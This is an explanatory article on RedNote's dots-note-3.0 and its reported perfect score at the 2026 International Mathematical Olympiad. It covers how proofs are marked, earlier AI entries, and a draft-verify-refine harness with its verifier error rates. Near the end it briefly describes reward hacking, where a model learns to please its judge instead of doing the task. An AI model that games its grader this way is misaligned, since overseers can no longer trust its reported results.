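# RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and its perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

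## The Olympiad, written proofs and earlier AI results

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, an AI system from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Olympiad's graders marked its solutions. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that this was the first perfect score by an AI model at the contest.

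### The contest

The IMO is a yearly mathematics competition for school students. It began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams of up to six from more than a hundred countries. Contestants must be under 20 and not yet enrolled at a university. According to the IMO, the exam runs over two consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics (roughly, counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. The organisers intend the first problem each day (Problems 1 and 4) to be the easiest and the last (Problems 3 and 6) to be the hardest. Contestants may not use calculators and must give a complete proof for every answer.

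Each of the six problems is worth up to seven points, in whole numbers, for a maximum of 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a jury of the team leaders approves the marking schemes before the exam. After the exam, the leaders and their deputies mark their own team's scripts, while coordinators, who are mathematicians supplied by the host organisation, mark them independently. The two sides then meet to agree a score, and refer any dispute they can't settle to the jury.

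Under the regulations, the problems should also be ones that no other competition has used, and everyone who has seen them must keep them secret until the exams are over. These rules are much of the contest's appeal to AI companies. As 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026) points out, a model that takes the test while the contest is on cannot have learned the solutions from its training data.

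In 2026, 666 contestants from 117 countries sat the Olympiad papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Both numbers were records, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) by MAA, the association that organises the American team. AFP reported that seven contestants, about one in a hundred, achieved full marks. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the medal boundaries as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze.

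A score of 29 is equivalent to four complete solutions plus one point. Kevin Wai of the British team reached it with 7s on four problems, a 1 on Problem 6 and a 0 on Problem 3. Even for the strongest teams, most of the lost points were on the hard problems. The American team came second and included two of the seven perfect scorers. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that all six members got full marks on Problems 1 and 4, but the team scored 27 out of 42 on Problem 3 and 30 out of 42 on Problem 6.

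### Why a proof is harder to mark than an answer

Many mathematics tests for AI require a number, which a program can check against a stored answer. The Olympiad requires a written proof, which can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Synced), describes how AI-written proofs can go wrong. A proof may read smoothly but rest on an unproved assumption, or include a deduction that holds in most cases but fails at a boundary. Sometimes the model cites a familiar-sounding theorem that does not exist. Comparing final answers catches none of these errors, so somebody has to check the proof line by line.

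Problem 1 of the 2026 Olympiad illustrates the difference. A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers, all greater than 1. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers m and n that are both greater than 1 and replaces them with gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). Here gcd(m, n) is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both m and n, and lcm(m, n) is the least common multiple, the smallest positive number that is a multiple of both. He continues for as long as he can.

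Suppose the board holds just 12 and 18. Their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the new numbers are 6 and 36/6 = 6. The next move replaces 6 and 6, whose gcd and lcm are both 6, with 6 and 1. The process then stops because only one number, 6, is greater than 1.

Contestants must prove (a) that every sequence of moves, from every possible starting board, stops after finitely many steps with exactly one number M greater than 1, and (b) that M does not depend on which moves Confucius chose. The calculation with 12 and 18 cannot illustrate (b), because with two numbers on the board he never has a choice. In that calculation M is 6, the gcd of 12 and 18, but M is not always the gcd of the starting numbers. Starting from 4 and 8, whose gcd is 4, the board goes to 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M is 2.

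Adding a third number, say 4, to the board with 12 and 18 lets Confucius choose which pair to start with. Starting with 12 and 18 leads to different boards than starting with 12 and 4, but he can finish at 6 either way. This is mild evidence for (b), but there are infinitely many starting boards, so no finite set of examples can cover them all.

Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives a proof that does, and it is short. For part (a), take any move on m and n:

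- If m and n have no common factor, their gcd is 1, so the board gains a 1. No later move can touch it, because moves only use numbers greater than 1. This can happen at most 2026 times, and it leaves the product of all the numbers on the board unchanged.
- If m and n do have a common factor, the two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is smaller than m × n. The product of the whole board therefore falls, and a positive whole number can fall only finitely often.

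So the moves eventually end, which happens only when fewer than two numbers greater than 1 are left. A careful script includes a step omitted from Chen's terse notes: a move can never turn both of its numbers into 1, since their lcm would then have to be 1. Hence exactly one number greater than 1 remains.

The key idea in part (b) is to look at one prime at a time. Suppose a prime p divides one of the chosen numbers x times and the other y times, with x no larger than y. After the move, p divides the gcd x times and the other new number y − x times. Since x and y have the same common divisors as x and y − x, the greatest common divisor of the two exponents stays the same. The greatest common divisor of *all* the exponents of p on the board therefore never changes. (A 1 on the board has exponent 0, which doesn't affect it.) At the end, every number except M is a 1, so this greatest common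 divisor is the exponent of p in M. The starting board therefore determines the exponent of every prime in M, and so determines M.

Here is the same argument on the worked case, where 12 is 2² × 3 and 18 is 2 × 3²:

| Board | Exponents of 2 | Exponents of 3 | gcd of the exponents, for each prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 6, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 and 1 |

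The last column never changes, so M is 2¹ × 3¹ = 6. With 4 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3. Their gcd is 1, which is why the surviving number was 2.

The IMO gives partial credit for progress, but the full seven points only for a complete and correct proof. A contestant who submitted only the moves from 12 and 18 to 6 and 1, even with every line correct, would have proved neither (a) nor (b) and could expect a score close to zero. Markers also have to distinguish complete proofs from nearly complete ones, which requires knowing what a missing step should be. All six British contestants got 7 on Problem 1, but IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows scores of 5 and 6 for two members of the team that finished 57th, which suggests that their proofs were mostly complete but had gaps.

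### AI at the Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

One way to avoid the marking problem is to have a computer check the proof. A *formal proof* is written as code in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A *natural-language proof*, the kind contestants write, is ordinary mathematical prose with symbols and has no such guarantee.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a formal approach in 2024 with two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, human experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the proofs back into ordinary language, and the computation took two to three days, while contestants get nine hours in all. In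 Google's own 2024 account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one problem took minutes and the slowest took three days. The boundary for gold that year was 29, according to IMO's *Results*, so the systems' score was at silver-medal level, one point short of gold.

A year later Google entered a language model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by producing text piece by piece. Gemini worked directly from the official problem statements and produced natural-language proofs within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems perfectly, for 35 points. The IMO's coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria they used for students, but they reviewed only the answers, not the system that produced them. The cutoff for gold in 2025 was also 35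 points, and 72 of the 630 human contestants reached it, including five who had full marks by AFP's count.

OpenAI announced 35 points on the same problems, with an experimental model that it had not released. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or tools. OpenAI's own panel of three former IMO medallists graded the proofs independently of one another. An outside body marked Google's proofs alongside those of the students, but did not mark OpenAI's.

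Both companies used *reinforcement learning*, which has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it towards the behaviour that earns more reward. Each attempt has to be marked. A program can easily check a numerical answer, but somebody has to read a proof. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought Olympiad problems were still too hard for AI to solve in real time, and gave marking as one reason, saying "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The results came out the next month. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom Willison quotes, attributed the company's success to new general-purpose techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. His example was Olympiad proofs, which run to pages and take experts hours to grade. OpenAI did not explain the techniques at the time.

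The other shared feature was *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Gemini Deep Think used it to explore several solutions in parallel and combine them before settling on an answer. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching Olympiad questions.

Extra computation can also go into a *harness*, a program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and passes its output from one step to the next. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* tested a harness on the 2025 problems, using three commercially available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Without it, the models scored between 21 and 38 per cent on the best of 32 attempts at each problem. With the harness, which made them check and revise their proofs, each solved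 five of the six problems. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the solutions, but the other two models predate the problems. Ordinary commercial models could therefore match much of the 2025 achievement when run in a suitable harness.

RedNote first entered the Olympiad in 2026. The Shanghai company owns Xiaohongshu, a social app that resembles Instagram and has the same Chinese name as the company. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, reports that RedNote's AI laboratory, dots studio, described its contest entry as a harness around one of its own language models, closely related to the model it published in August 2026. The system wrote its proofs in natural language, as Google's and OpenAI's did in 2025, but it could also run Python code while working on a problem.

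## How the 2026 test was run and marked

The students sat their papers on Wednesday 15 and Thursday 16 July 2026, and dots-note-3.0 worked on the same problems afterwards. RedNote entered it in a separate exercise, run alongside the contest, in which AI companies could submit proofs for marking. The IMO's regulations restrict the contest to school students, so an AI system cannot win a medal, although several headlines said RedNote had won one.

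Most public information about the 2026 test comes from RedNote's statement and press reports. 网易 gives the fullest description of the procedure, and an AFP story carried by GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, adds quotes from the company.

### From the problem sheet to the PDF

The AI teams received each day's three problems only after the students had finished that day's exam, so RedNote could not have trained its model on them.

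Even before a live contest, a company can train a model on the problems and solutions of the 66 earlier Olympiads and of similar competitions, much as students prepare. 网易 therefore goes too far in arguing that the live format rules out targeted training altogether. The score is evidence of how well the model solves new problems of a familiar kind.

Sending the problems out late also creates a small risk that a system with web access and enough time might find somebody else's proof. The problems start to circulate once hundreds of students have left the exam hall, and solutions follow. The reports on RedNote's system mention Python as a tool but not web search, which suggests that it worked offline but doesn't establish it. The solution to Problem 3 is also some evidence against copying because, according to 机器之心, it avoids the approach that human contestants usually take.

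The system received the problems in English, written in LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to type formulas. Nobody translated them into a formal language first, as Google's experts did in 2024. This matters because a translator can unintentionally do part of the solver's work. In Problem 1, for example, describing the blackboard as a list of prime exponents instead of a list of numbers would be accurate, but it would give away the main idea of part (b).

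RedNote said in its statement that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during the test. According to 网易, the staff's only job was to keep the system running. This excludes hints and corrections. It should also exclude a mathematician choosing the best of ten drafts to submit. Choosing between drafts is a large part of the difficulty, and the system had to do it without human help.

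It is unclear what "keeping the system running" includes. If a run crashes or stalls and an engineer restarts it, the system gets a fresh attempt at the problem, and the published descriptions don't say whether that was allowed. It is also unclear who enforced the rule. Invigilators watch the students, but none of the reports mentions an observer at RedNote, so for now the claim that the system had no human help rests mostly on the company's word.

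The ban also applied only to the test itself. RedNote's engineers had built the harness beforehand, including any general instructions for the model, which could have included a good deal of advice about Olympiad problems. Google openly did something like this in 2025.

### The deadline and the missing numbers

The teams had to submit their answers as PDF files by a deadline. A deadline stops a company from computing indefinitely or revising its proofs after seeing other people's. How strict this one was depends on how long the teams had, which does not seem to be public. GMA News mentions "a specified time limit" and 网易 mentions a set period, but neither gives a figure.

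Nothing in the reports indicates that the system had the same limit as the students, four and a half hours per day. 网易 gives times for Google's earlier systems but none for RedNote's. RedNote also does not appear to have published how long its system took, how much computing it used, or how many drafts it wrote for each problem.

Of these, the hours are probably the least informative, because a company can do a huge amount of work in a short time by running a thousand copies of a model side by side. The number of drafts would be more informative.

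Suppose a system writes a correct proof one time in ten, on each of six equally hard problems, and can always recognise a correct proof among its own drafts. With one draft per problem, its chance of a perfect score is one in a million. With 32 drafts per problem, the chance of at least one correct draft for a given problem is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 per cent, and the chance of solving all six is about 81 per cent. A system that is right nine times in ten but writes only one draft per problem would solve all six about 53 per cent of the time.

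The calculation overstates how well the weaker system would do, because no real model recognises its correct proofs every time, and drafts from the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Still, a score of 42 alone doesn't show whether a model nearly always solves such problems or rarely solves them but makes many attempts and chooses well between them.

Richard Chen reports that the "note" model is the lightest in RedNote's dots3 family. Each call to it probably costs less than a call to the larger models, but the total cost depends on how many calls the harness made.

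### Who marked the proofs

According to 网易, IMO graders from several countries marked the PDFs to the official standard. This was an improvement on private marking, in which a company chooses its own judges, as OpenAI did in 2025 with three former medallists. Such judges may be strict, but outsiders have to trust that they are.

The host organisation supplies the coordinators, and in 2026 the hosts were the Chinese Mathematical Society and the Shanghai education commission, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). RedNote is a Shanghai company, so if only local mathematicians had marked its proofs, people would have had reason to suspect home advantage. The graders came from several countries, which largely answers that worry, although their names and number don't seem to be public.

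The IMO also has ties to the AI industry. In *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026), the IMO describes OpenAI as a "Diamond sponsor" of its association and thanks the company for giving the top students a year's subscription. This gives little reason to suspect the IMO of favouring RedNote, which competes with OpenAI.

Evan Chen, whose solution to Problem 1 appeared earlier, was an IMO coordinator in 2024 and 2025. He explains in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that each problem's marking scheme covers the typical kinds of progress and how many points each is worth.

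A scheme of this kind works best on typical solutions. A former reserve for an IMO team, commenting on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a post about the 2025 contest, points out that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to grade. A messy or unusual one takes longer because the coordinators have to work out for themselves whether it is valid. If part of the argument is missing, they also have to judge consistently how serious the gap is, so that everyone with the same gap loses the same points.

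This last difficulty didn't affect RedNote's score much. Each of its six proofs received the full 7 points, so the graders didn't have to decide how much partial credit to give a proof with a gap. Their main task was to establish that each proof was complete and correct. It also matters little whether RedNote had anyone to argue for more points, as a team leader does for a student, because its score was already perfect.

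RedNote has put its proof of Problem 3 online, and 机器之心 links to it, so any mathematician can check it for mistakes rather than rely entirely on the graders. But nobody can similarly check the conditions under which the system wrote it.

### What the IMO certified

NetEase reports that dots-note-3.0 was the first Chinese model to receive official certification at the IMO's gold-medal level, and the second in the world after Google's Gemini. The wording of the certificate does not seem to be public. According to the reports, IMO graders read six proofs and awarded each 7 points, for a total of 42, which is 13 points above the students' boundary for gold.

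The IMO has published very little about AI entries in 2026. As of late November, its 2026 news page listed six items, dated from 16 May to 24 July. None of them announces results for AI systems, so readers can't use the page to confirm the mark the IMO gave RedNote. The IMO's closing statement, *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (2026), congratulates the contestants and thanks the coordinators but doesn't mention AI.

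More was public in 2025, at least about Google. Dawn (2025) carried a statement by IMO president Gregor Dolinar that Google had quoted in its announcement. Dolinar confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". He commented only on the written solutions, which were all that the coordinators had reviewed, and did not vouch for the system that produced them.

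Particle News, in *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at math olympiad prompting benchmarking debate*, summarises Dolinar's wider position that year: a correct proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, but the Olympiad is not a benchmark for AI. This seems the right way to read the 2026 mark too. Nothing in the reports suggests that the graders inspected RedNote's harness, logs or computing bill. Their certification supports the claim that the six proofs are correct, but not claims about cost, speed or whether the system would succeed on a second run.

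The distinction had already drawn complaints after the 2025 contest. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing Google as part of an "inaugural cohort" whose results IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's volunteer graders objected that talk of official grading had misled people, and called for test conditions to be published in advance. Minutes from July 2025 of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI, 2025) also record a committee member's warning about the "immense backlash" at the IMO over the AI companies, mainly because of a lack of transparency.

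The IMO publishes every student's marks, including the zeros, but *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises the worry that AI companies face no such exposure. A company with a poor score can keep quiet. No public list of the 2026 AI entries seems to exist, so it's impossible to tell how many entrants there were besides RedNote. This doesn't affect RedNote's own score, but it leaves the share of AI systems that did well under official conditions unknown, and announcements alone will make that share look higher than it was.

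The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a different contest for school students, showed that clear rules are feasible when it published a rulebook for its 2026 track for AI models. *Rules & Format* covers eligibility, procedure, evaluation, ranking and how the organisers publish the results. If the IMO had an equivalent document for its AI entries, the length of RedNote's deadline would probably be known.

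### The closing date and the claim to be first

Reports differ on whether the Olympiad ended on 20 or 21 July. The host school's account, SHSID's *The 67th International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO 2026) Concludes in Shanghai* (2026), places the closing ceremony on the afternoon of Monday 20 July, and Richard Chen also gives Monday as the end. Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026) gives the competition dates as 10 to 21 July. Both can be right if the longer period includes a day for the teams to travel home.

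In 2025, the IMO's board asked AI companies to hold back their results for a while to avoid taking attention from the students. OpenAI announced its score before any official validation, and Hassabis criticised it publicly. Whether or not the board repeated its request in 2026, RedNote's score was in the news by the morning of 22 July, two days after the ceremony.

Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia, on the same day. Richard Chen nevertheless calls RedNote's the first perfect score by an AI model, while GMA News treats the two companies together as the first to announce one. RedNote's own claim is narrower: no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. Huawei's result doesn't contradict this, because the claim compares 2026 with earlier years, when the best officially marked AI score was Google's 35. The AFP story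 explicitly links only RedNote's score to marking by the IMO, and leaves unclear who marked Celia's answers. It also mentions an investor, Deedy Das, who gave the problems to four other models himself and reported a perfect 42 points for each. RedNote and Huawei were therefore the first companies to announce perfect scores for their own systems, but theirs were not the only perfect scores reported.

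## How the system writes, checks and repairs a proof

For each problem, the harness had the model write several draft proofs, look for faults in them and rewrite them to produce the one finished proof that the graders saw. RedNote's announcement, as van Weelie reports it, gives only an outline: the harness generated proofs recursively, feeding its own output back in, and used tools to evaluate and improve them. 机器之心 gives the fullest description, with three steps called Proof, Verify and Refine.

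### From first draft to finished proof

Problem 1, which involves 2026 numbers on a blackboard, can illustrate the steps. The drafts below are invented because RedNote has published finished work but no drafts.

The Proof step takes the problem in its original LaTeX and produces several candidate proofs, ideally using different approaches. For Problem 1, one draft might track the product of the numbers on the board. Another might try to show that the surviving number M is always the greatest common divisor of the starting numbers. The step fails if every draft relies on the same wrong idea, because the later steps have no good draft to work on.

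Moshkov, Ge and colleagues describe a similar loop in much more detail in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). They built the entry of the chip company NVIDIA, which official graders also marked in 2026, and published nearly everything about it. To vary the first drafts, they used three differently trained versions of the model and eight sets of instructions, such as to prove small supporting results first or to look for counterexamples. On a test set of 30 problems, first drafts from two of these versions produced accepted proofs for 18. Seven of the 18 came only from the first version and five only from the second. Doubling the number of drafts from the first version recovered just one of those five, so adding the second version helped much more than generating extra drafts with the first.

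The Verify step takes the problem and a draft, judges whether the argument is correct and complete, and lists faults and suggested improvements. Suppose the first draft shows that the moves must end and concludes that exactly one number greater than 1 is left. The verifier should flag that the draft never rules out a board with no such number, a gap that one sentence can fill. The second draft has a worse problem because its main claim is false, as the board with 4 and 8 showed.

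A verifier can mistakenly reject a good proof or accept a bad one. The documentation of *FM-Pochi-32B*, a small open model trained for a loop of this kind, warns of "hallucinated rigor", meaning fluent proofs in which the model has made up a step that everything else depends on. Such a proof has the tone and layout of a sound one, so a reader who skims it will probably accept it.

The Refine step produces a revised proof from the drafts and the criticisms. According to 机器之心, it also combines material from several rounds into the version for submission. For Problem 1, it might add the missing sentence to the first draft, remove the false claim from the second, and take the argument about prime exponents from a third.

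Revision can create new faults. A model may cover a gap with smoother wording instead of filling it. Merging drafts can also introduce errors, since the letter n may mean different things in different drafts, or a supporting result may depend on an assumption that only its original draft made. A merged proof therefore needs a fresh reading, which is a good reason to send it through the loop again.

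Merging may not help. Moshkov and colleagues found that revising from several proofs at once did not improve their final results, and they settled on revising each promising proof separately, with up to eight criticisms attached. They also found that discarding weak drafts too aggressively could lose ones that later led to correct proofs. RedNote doesn't seem to have published a similar comparison, so it is unclear how much merging contributed to its results.

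Revision can help. On NVIDIA's 30 test problems, the full system had an accepted proof for 13 after the first round, 23 after the second and 25 by the eighth. But in the contest, three of the system's four full-mark proofs were first-round drafts, so the loop helped mainly by identifying good proofs that the model had already written.

### The settings RedNote has not disclosed

In outline, the published descriptions amount to this:

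```
read the problem in LaTeX
write N candidate proofs            [N: not disclosed]
repeat:                             [number of rounds: not disclosed]
    for each proof:
        look for missing conditions,
        logical jumps and weak steps  [readings per proof: not disclosed]
    revise the proofs, merge what survives
                                    [rule for what survives: not disclosed]
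until the stopping rule is met      [rule: not disclosed]
choose one proof and submit it      [method of choice: not disclosed]

Python is available while the model works
                                    [which steps use it: not disclosed]
```

RedNote has also not said whether one model does every step or a separately trained verifier checks the proofs. The published model's page, dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, lists a full report as "coming soon" and gives no settings for the Olympiad harness.

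Two comparable systems provide examples of such settings. The FM-Pochi-32B column lists the settings that system used for its reported result on the 2026 problems.

| Setting | dots-note-3.0 | Moshkov and colleagues | FM-Pochi-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round drafts per problem | not disclosed | 384 | 64 |
| Readings of each proof | not disclosed | 16 | 32 |
| Maximum rounds | not disclosed | 8 | 8 |
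| Who reads the proofs | not disclosed | two of the three model versions | the same model that writes them |

NVIDIA's system stopped working on a problem after a round in which a proof received full marks on all 16 readings. If no proof met that standard, it used the highest-ranked one. To make the final choice, the system followed a second set of instructions modelled on Olympiad marking. It marked each remaining proof 48 times on a scale from 0 to 7 and submitted the one with the highest average to the graders.

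This takes a lot of computing. The NVIDIA system generated about 2.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, across the six problems. It needed fewer than 6 million to find its proof of Problem 1 and 227 million for Problem 2. RedNote's system could have used far more or far fewer in total.

The loop's settings alone would not explain a score of 42, even if all of them were known. FM-Pochi-32B checked each proof twice as many times as NVIDIA's system did, but scored 21 to NVIDIA's 30. When FM-Pochi-32B's developers reran it with twice as many drafts and checks, they reported full marks on the same three problems as before. A loop can help a model produce proofs that it is able to write some of the time, but it tends not to help with problems beyond the model's ability. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* showed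 how large the improvement can be for strong commercial models.

### Python, and what "only natural language" means

网易 writes that dots-note-3.0 used only natural language from reading the problem to writing the proof, but later in the same article says the model combined natural language with running Python code. The two statements are compatible if "only natural language" means no Lean and no translation of the problems, both of which 机器之心 reports.

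Working without Lean makes the system more flexible, since it can use any argument a mathematician could write down. Python does not replace Lean's proof checker, because a Python program only runs the calculations the model specifies and does not check the proof itself.

These calculations can still be useful. On Problem 1, a short program could try every order of moves on all 20,825 boards of three numbers between 2 and 50. It would find that M never depends on the order on these boards, which would suggest that part (b) is probably true before the model looks for a proof. The same program would disprove the claim about the greatest common divisor almost at once. For a problem that asks for a best possible value, small cases can suggest which value to aim for. Python can also do long algebra, where language models, like people, make sign errors.

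Only a counterexample is conclusive here. If a proof claims that something holds for all whole numbers and the program finds an exception, the claim is false, provided that the program is correct. A search that finds no exception proves much less. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that stopped at 39 would find no exception, but at n = 40 the result is 1681, which is 41 × 41.

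Checking cases can amount to a proof if the rest of the argument shows that there are only finitely many. Markers who have only a PDF would still need to see the cases worked out, because they cannot trust the output of a program they have not seen. Also, if the model has misread the problem, its code will probably contain the same mistake, and the calculation will then seem to confirm the misreading.

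Reports differ on where the system used Python. Van Weelie mentions tools for evaluating and improving proofs, which suggests that it used Python in the Verify and Refine steps, while 网易 describes code as part of solving the problems. Both may be right. Such a loop doesn't require Python, since NVIDIA's system reached the gold threshold without any tools.

### The cost of accepting a wrong proof

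RedNote can submit only one of the model's drafts per problem, so the verifier's judgements matter a great deal. The arithmetic below illustrates how much, using invented figures because RedNote has published no error rates.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 drafts, 300 correct and 700 flawed. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones, or 270. Its *false positive rate*, the share of flawed proofs it accepts, determines how many of the 700 flawed drafts it accepts too.

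| | False positive rate 20% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted | 270 | 270 |
| Flawed drafts accepted | 140 | 14 |
| Chance that an accepted proof is correct | 66% | 95% |
| Chance that six accepted proofs are all correct | 8% | 74% |

The last row is the row above raised to the sixth power, assuming the six problems are equally hard and independent. The writer is equally good in both columns, so the better reader alone raises the chance of a perfect score from about one in twelve to about three in four.

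An accepted proof is less likely to be correct on a harder problem, because fewer of the drafts are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts are correct, the better verifier accepts 18 of them and about 20 of the 980 flawed ones, so an accepted proof is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. On an easy problem with 700 correct drafts, 99 per cent of the proofs the same verifier accepts are correct. With five easy problems and one hard one, the chance that all six accepted proofs are correct is about 46 per cent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the hard problem.

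If the model cannot solve the problem, extra drafts make it more likely that a wrong proof will be accepted. If it writes 100 flawed drafts and the checker wrongly accepts 2 per cent of flawed proofs, with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 per cent, so a loop that stops at the first accepted proof will usually stop on a wrong one.

Rejecting a correct proof is much cheaper. Moshkov and colleagues point out that the proof stays in the pool, usually near the top, and can come back in a later round, whereas a false positive ends the search. They chose a very strict verifier for this reason, and measured what it cost them by checking 300 proofs from their own test run. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct. The paper gives the results as percentages, which work out to 123 correct proofs and 177 flawed ones:

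| Who read the proof, and what acceptance required | Correct proofs accepted, of 123 | Flawed proofs accepted, of 177 |
|---|---|---|
| General-release model, all 8 readings in favour | 95 | 56 |
| Two specially trained versions, all 16 in favour | 23 | 2 |
| Same two versions, at least 14 of 16 in favour | 50 | 30 |

With the general-release model as reader, 63 per cent of the accepted proofs were correct, close to the worse of the two invented cases. With the rule that NVIDIA used in the contest, the figure was 92 per cent. That rule turned away four out of five correct proofs. Letting two readings out of 16 dissent would have recovered 27 of those, along with 28 flawed ones. (The 300 proofs included an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring ones, so these rates would not hold for an ordinary batch of drafts.)

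### When the writer and the verifier make the same mistake

An obvious way to improve a weak verifier is to have it read every proof twice and accept only those that pass both times. In the invented example, two independent readings would cut the false positive rate from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, and 81 per cent of correct proofs would still pass. About 90 per cent of accepted proofs would then be correct, and the chance that six in a row were all correct would rise from 8 per cent to about 52 per cent.

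Repeated checking works only if the second reading has an independent chance of catching what the first one missed, and often it doesn't. A model puts a false step into a proof because the step looked plausible given what it had learned, and the step is likely to look plausible again when the same model checks the proof. The worst errors in a draft are therefore often the ones the model is least able to detect. If one flawed draft in ten contains an error that the model always misses, the false positive rate can't fall below 10 per cent, however many times the model reads each draft.

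According to NVIDIA's figures, the general-release model gave full marks in all eight readings to 56 of the 177 flawed proofs, or 32 per cent. If the readings had been independent and all the flawed proofs equally hard to detect, the model would have had to pass 87 per cent of them in each reading. More likely, certain proofs repeatedly fooled the model.

All three versions of NVIDIA's model had given one incorrect proof full marks in all eight of their readings, 24 in total, but the jury gave it 0 out of 7. The proof relied on a symmetry between columns that the problem did not have, and an explicit counterexample shows that its final answer was wrong. NVIDIA's system had no access to Python. A program that tried small cases might well have found a counterexample, because the result of a calculation does not depend on how convincing the prose is. This case is probably the best argument for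 RedNote's decision to give its model tools.

Using checkers with different training also helps catch flawed proofs. One of NVIDIA's two specially trained versions accepted eight flawed proofs when it was the only checker. The other rejected six of those eight, while the general-release model would have rejected only two. However, all three versions derive from the same earlier model, which limits how different their mistakes can be.

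DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had a related problem with its proof-writing system DeepSeekMath-V2. In *deepseekMathv2 IDA*, Yin quotes the developers' observation that the model could use outside criticism to improve a proof but judged its own work less rigorously than a verifier trained to check proofs. If RedNote's system used one model for everything, it faced the same difficulty. Asking for criticism in a separate call, without the reasoning that led to the draft, may help a little, because the model is then given only the written argument.

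Using models from several companies doesn't remove the problem entirely. On the 2026 Olympiad problems, NVIDIA's verifier and the outside jury both estimated the system's total at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30, and the difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where each proof earned a single point. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. It was fairly mild, because the system kept searching on both problems until time ran out and apparently never accepted either proof as complete.

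### "Recursive self-criticism" and self-improvement

According to 机器之心, the dots team calls its loop "recursive self-criticism" (递归自我批判) and considers it a precondition for *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new ability to improve further. The team reasons that a model must find what is wrong with its current answer before further attempts have a clear direction.

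Recursive self-improvement usually means much more than an AI system improving its answers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes it as starting with an AI system capable of developing its own successor. He compares this to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without any outside technology. RedNote's harness improves its proofs but does not improve itself.

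The harness changes the text of a proof. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, changed during the test. If the weights stayed fixed, finding faults in its proof of one problem could not have made the model less likely to repeat them on the next.

Using criticism to improve a model's weights requires a separate training process. Engineers must collect proofs and verdicts, turn the verdicts into rewards or examples, adjust the weights and test the result. NVIDIA's engineers did this before the contest, and much of the criticism that improved their model came from models made by DeepSeek. Those models wrote the example proofs and criticisms used to train one of the specialised versions, and helped select the problems for the other.

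False positives also do more harm in training than in the contest, where a wrong verdict can lose at most seven points. If the verdict serves as a reward, training makes the model more likely to write proofs with the same flaw, so a model that grades its own proofs could train its successor to make errors that it fails to catch. *MaxProof*, a post by another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, on training its model M3, lists false positives and reward hacking among the difficulties of using a verifier this way. In reward hacking, a model learns to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the task.

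RedNote's claim that self-criticism is a precondition for self-improvement is too strong as a general rule, even though it doesn't imply that self-criticism is enough on its own. A system can improve without criticising itself if something else reliably checks its work. Lean checked the proofs of Google's AlphaProof, and a model that writes software can learn from whether the software passes its tests. AI can also help to build AI in ways that have little to do with judging proofs. 机器之心's *Anthropic宣告「递归自我提升」时代到来，LLM如何实现自我进化？* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging.

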